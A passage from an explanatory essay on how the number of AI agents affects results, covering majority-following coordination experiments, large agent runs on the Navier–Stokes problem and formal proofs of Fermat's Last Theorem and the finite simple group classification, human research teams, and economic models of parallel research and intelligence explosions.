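However, the agents had no reason to answer a stranger's exam question, and the test did not include a human social network, where such posts might also go unanswered. The results show that putting a huge number of agents on one platform doesn't make them collectively intelligent, but not how well the same agents would do if someone organised them.

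### Agreement without a right answer

Large groups of agents can coordinate when there is very little to decide. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes a simulation in which each agent starts with one of two meaningless letters. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's choices and chooses again. The agents are not told to agree, and they have no memory of earlier rounds.

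For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picks the first letter follows the formula

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first letter's lead as a share of the group. β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first letter, m is 0.2. An agent then picks that letter 50% of the time if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

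When β is below 1, a lead tends to fade. Reaching full agreement in a reasonable time requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since β usually falls as the group grows, most models have a critical size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

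The preprint compares these sizes with informal human groups, which reach about 150 to 300 people. But that range concerns how many relationships people can maintain, and maintaining relationships is much harder than picking a letter after reading a list. The version published in 2026 specifies how the agents coordinate in its title, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

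Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms line up in a magnet, and those atoms also act as a unit without being intelligent. De Marzo told Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the results don't show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

Agents can also agree without pooling their opinions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), agents exchanged messages over several rounds and usually reached a consensus. That consensus depended strongly on the subject and the models' built-in biases, and very little on the opinions the agents started with. De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless letters partly to avoid such biases, because models are strongly biased toward "Yes" over "No".

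Removing bias from each agent may not prevent bias in the group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that groups can develop strong biases even when their members show none individually. According to Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, interaction can also magnify or overturn agents' individual preferences, and these effects are not simply proportional to group size.

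## Returns to hundreds, thousands or millions of agents

Most of the controlled experiments described so far used fewer than a hundred agents. Companies have put much larger groups to work on famous mathematical problems, but they did not set out to measure the effect of size.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

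OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and on some easier questions, using an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The company steered them as follows:

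1. It gave groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Some looked for a proof that the motion always stays smooth, and others for a counterexample.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and proved that these can break down. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution.
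3. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time it used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from every group and passed them on in new prompts.
4. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received the pooled insights. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

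Agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents over 88 hours, that averages 270 messages per agent, or one every 20 minutes, and 13 million tokens, or 41 a second. These averages are rough, because the totals may include other groups and many agents probably joined late.

The average agent wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so it probably spent most of its effort on its own work. It probably didn't read most of the other agents' messages, because even at 100 tokens each, 2.7 million messages would come to 270 million tokens, about twenty times what the agent wrote.

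A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a hundred years to write 130 billion tokens. The group could do that much work in four days because of its size, though some of the work may have been unnecessary.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. If that continued for ten years, the Navier–Stokes run would cost about six dollars.

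Nobody can tell how much the group's size or its communication contributed, because there was no run by fewer agents or by 10,000 agents that couldn't exchange messages. The model also improved during the project, and the agents had the Euler solution to work from. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines an infinite cascade of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their version required an outside force too irregular to satisfy the prize's conditions, but the agents found a version with a smooth force.

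A much smaller team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked on related problems for most of a year with help from several companies' AI models. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first. It says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models.

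### Checking two long proofs

To formalize a proof is to rewrite it so that a computer can check it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. The formal proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it had been split into. Any agent could split a statement or look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had a separate file, so agents could work at the same time without editing the same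 file.

Anthropic then had 1,000 agents (one leader and 999 helpers) reproduce the proof without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent needed its own virtual machine. In earlier tests, about 100 agents shared one machine, which ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs.

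| Project | Agents | Time | Amount written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalize | 130 billion tokens |
| Fermat, first formalization | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion tokens, 13 million lines of Lean |
| Fermat, second formalization | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion tokens, 1.9 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines |

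The second Fermat team finished nine times as fast as the first. It needed a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast. The saving in tokens probably came more from a newer model and a head start than from extra agents, since the team began with a list of 59 milestones and 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved. The team grew from dozens of agents to 1,000 but wrote only about three times as fast, so the average agent must have written much less per hour than in the first project, perhaps because many were waiting for work or for Lean to check their files.

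The last project in the table concerns groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. Every finite group can be broken down into simple ones, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them all. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed agents that formalized the whole proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The project drew on 715 papers and books, and the team gave the agents an initial blueprint. The work exposed a problem in a published argument, which the team avoided by taking another route.

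Another project, FormaTheoria, measured the benefit of working in parallel. According to a report in *China Science Daily*, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), the system formalized four theorems from the classification. It was 4.2 times as fast when it worked on independent tasks at the same time as when it did not.

One of FormaTheoria's theorems rests on a network of 30,298 statements whose longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. Suppose each statement takes one unit of time and has to wait for the ones it depends on. One agent would need 30,298 units, and no number of agents could finish in fewer than 458. The largest possible speedup would be about 66 times, and a thousand agents would be idle most of the time.

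Agents that formalize a known proof can partly avoid this limit. Once someone has written down the statements, an agent can assume the earlier ones and prove the last one before anyone has proved the others. The Fermat team's list of milestones allowed this. Mathematicians looking for a new proof often don't know the later steps until they have completed the earlier ones. Success at formalization is therefore weak evidence that a thousand agents can discover things much faster than ten.

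### Large human collaborations

About 100 mathematicians wrote the original classification of finite simple groups over several decades, in more than 500 articles totalling about 15,000 pages. They had a sixteen-step plan, which Daniel Gorenstein had set out in 1972, but no complete way to check one another's work. Closing one important gap in the proof took over twenty years and two volumes totalling 1,220 pages.

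The agents were checking a proof that already existed, so comparing their 24 days with those decades would be unfair. A closer comparison is with human formalization. Fifteen people spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. FormaTheoria formalized that theorem and three others in about seven months, though it benefited from more than a decade of improvements in proof-checking software.

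Human mathematicians were already formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic announced its result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads that effort, notes in his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that the agents used a 1995 account of the proof, while he has been formalizing a modern one.

Human groups have also tried to discover new mathematics in large open collaborations. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting anyone to comment on his blog and help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns in high-dimensional grids. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

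A later Polymath project built on Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The collaborators lowered that number to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then found a different method that lowered it to 600. He joined the project, and together they reached 246. The group was very good at improving a number that everyone could measure, but both big advances came from individuals.

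Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found something similar in scientific teams when they analysed nearly 20 million papers and 2 million patents in 2007. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors at the start of that period, and 2.1 times as many by the end.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used citations to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products to estimate how disruptive each one was. A paper probably opened a new direction if later work cites it without the sources it built on, and probably developed an existing one if later work cites it together with those sources. By this measure, small teams more often disrupt a field and large teams more often develop it. The same person's papers were also less disruptive when they came from larger teams,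 so the pattern doesn't come only from different people choosing different team sizes. It could still arise because people tend to form large teams for problems they already know how to approach.

The Navier–Stokes proof fits this pattern, since two mathematicians developed an unusual strategy and a very large group of agents completed it. But it is a single case. The human data cover teams much smaller than 10,000 and can't show whether agents face the same trade-off.

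### How economists model extra researchers

Economists who study growth often assume that technology advances at the rate

growth rate = c × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here N is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The power λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The economist Charles Jones called this "stepping on toes". The power β measures how quickly progress becomes harder as technology improves.

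Holding A fixed shows how much λ matters.

| Increase in researchers | Increase in output if λ = 0.4 | Increase in output if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times | 40 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 251 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 251 times | 63,000 times |

To do ten years of research in one year, a company would need 18 times as many researchers if λ is 0.8 and 316 times as many if it is 0.4. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no limit on how much extra workers can speed up a job, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in a day.

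Historical data don't determine λ very well. Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 0.8, that increase should have raised output tenfold, so progress must have become ten times as hard. If λ is 0.4, output should have risen 3.2-fold, so progress became only 3.2 times as hard. The data fit both explanations because, when growth is steady, they determine only the ratio λ/β.

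Distinguishing them would require a sudden change in the number of researchers while technology stayed the same. That almost never happens with people, but an operator can arrange it with agents in an afternoon. Even if λ were measured with people, the result might not apply to agents. It should be lower for copies of an agent because they share more mistakes and often choose the same tasks, but higher because they can share results at once and need no training.

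### More speed or more ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that more agents mainly help solve many problems faster. On harder problems, he finds that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that, without better ways to divide such problems, even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones.

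Naam compares measured gains from parallel agents with the curves assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He counts the gain from going from one agent to ten as one unit. If each tenfold increase added the same amount, going from one agent to a billion would gain nine units. Under the economists' formula, it would gain about 2,600 units with λ at 0.4 and 3 million with λ at 0.8. Experiments with a hundred agents can't reliably show which curve will hold for a billion, and Naam notes that he has less experimental data than he would like.

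One reason to expect small gains is the way agents fail on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional stretch of a certain length. An agent that completes one stretch half the time would complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and twenty about once in a million. With a perfect verifier, a thousand independent agents would have a 62% chance of completing the ten-stretch task at least once, and a million would have about the same chance on the twenty-stretch task. Multiplying the number of agents by a thousand would therefore only double the length of the task they could handle.

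Agents do much better if they can check and share each finished stretch. In a group of twelve, the chance that at least one agent completes a given stretch is 99.98%, so the group would get through all twenty stretches 99.5% of the time, more often than a million agents that don't share. The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently and that the check never lets an error through, which is closest to the truth in formal mathematics.

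Park and colleagues found that communicating teams had a larger advantage as they grew, which is evidence against the strongest version of Naam's argument. But those teams were very small, and the trend may not continue to thousands of agents.

Measured returns also depend on what counts as success. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents working through networks of dependent steps, and scores them on the share of steps they finish and the highest value among the finished steps. The first score is close to what Naam means by speed, and the second is closer to ability. A group might keep finishing more steps long after its best result has stopped improving.

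Naam also cites evidence from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens stood for researchers and experiments for output, λ would be about 0.1. This is a poor estimate because experiments also need chips, which more agents don't supply. The extra tokens may also have made the experiments better instead of more numerous.

Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, questioned in his introduction how much the argument matters while models are improving so quickly. A few copies of next year's model might solve a problem that a million copies of today's can't. For example, the nearly 100 agents that solved the Euler problem used a model that OpenAI had started training only days earlier.

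Naam ends with predictions about what he calls a natural experiment in newly released data from Anthropic. Any such test has to separate the effect of the number of agents from everything else that affects the result. Comparing the two Fermat runs doesn't do this, because the larger team also had a newer model and more help.

### If agents improve the next agents

The return to more agents matters most if the agents do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all of that research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let those chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software further.

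In the economists' formula, if the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the level of software, A can replace N, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, so a low λ doesn't rule out an explosion. Progress would accelerate with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.3, but slow down with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.9.

Historical data are more useful here than for finding λ alone, because only the ratio λ/β matters. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which it finds is probably faster than research effort has grown. That would put λ/β above 1, making the feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought notes that fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once and that training each new model can take months, but it thinks more efficient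 experiments and shorter training runs could plausibly overcome both obstacles.

Naam reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier essay. He tentatively estimated that the feedback was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, questions the standard models' assumption that any increase in researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably several times over.

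He proposes that the rate of research progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. If a field's tools can make use of at most 10,000 researchers, and λ is 0.8 up to that point, then 10,000 researchers would produce about 1,600 times as much as one, and a million would produce no more than that. This ceiling wouldn't show up in the historical ratio λ/β, because human research has probably stayed below it.

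The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, Forethought's reasoning still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If the ceiling can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

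Trammell thinks switching from people to AI could cause a large one-time rise in the ceiling, because new agents can start with all the relevant context and share code and records without training. Better tools and infrastructure can also help raise it. In the Fermat projects, Prove2Me helped agents keep track of the remaining work, and separate virtual machines allowed 1,000 agents to run after 100 had strained a shared machine. Some delays would remain even with perfect coordination, because each step of a training run has to wait for the previous one.

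Copies also lack variety. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks that training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but that they are much less diverse today.

He proposes an experiment to measure how much research agents can do in parallel. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. The results could show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools can raise it.
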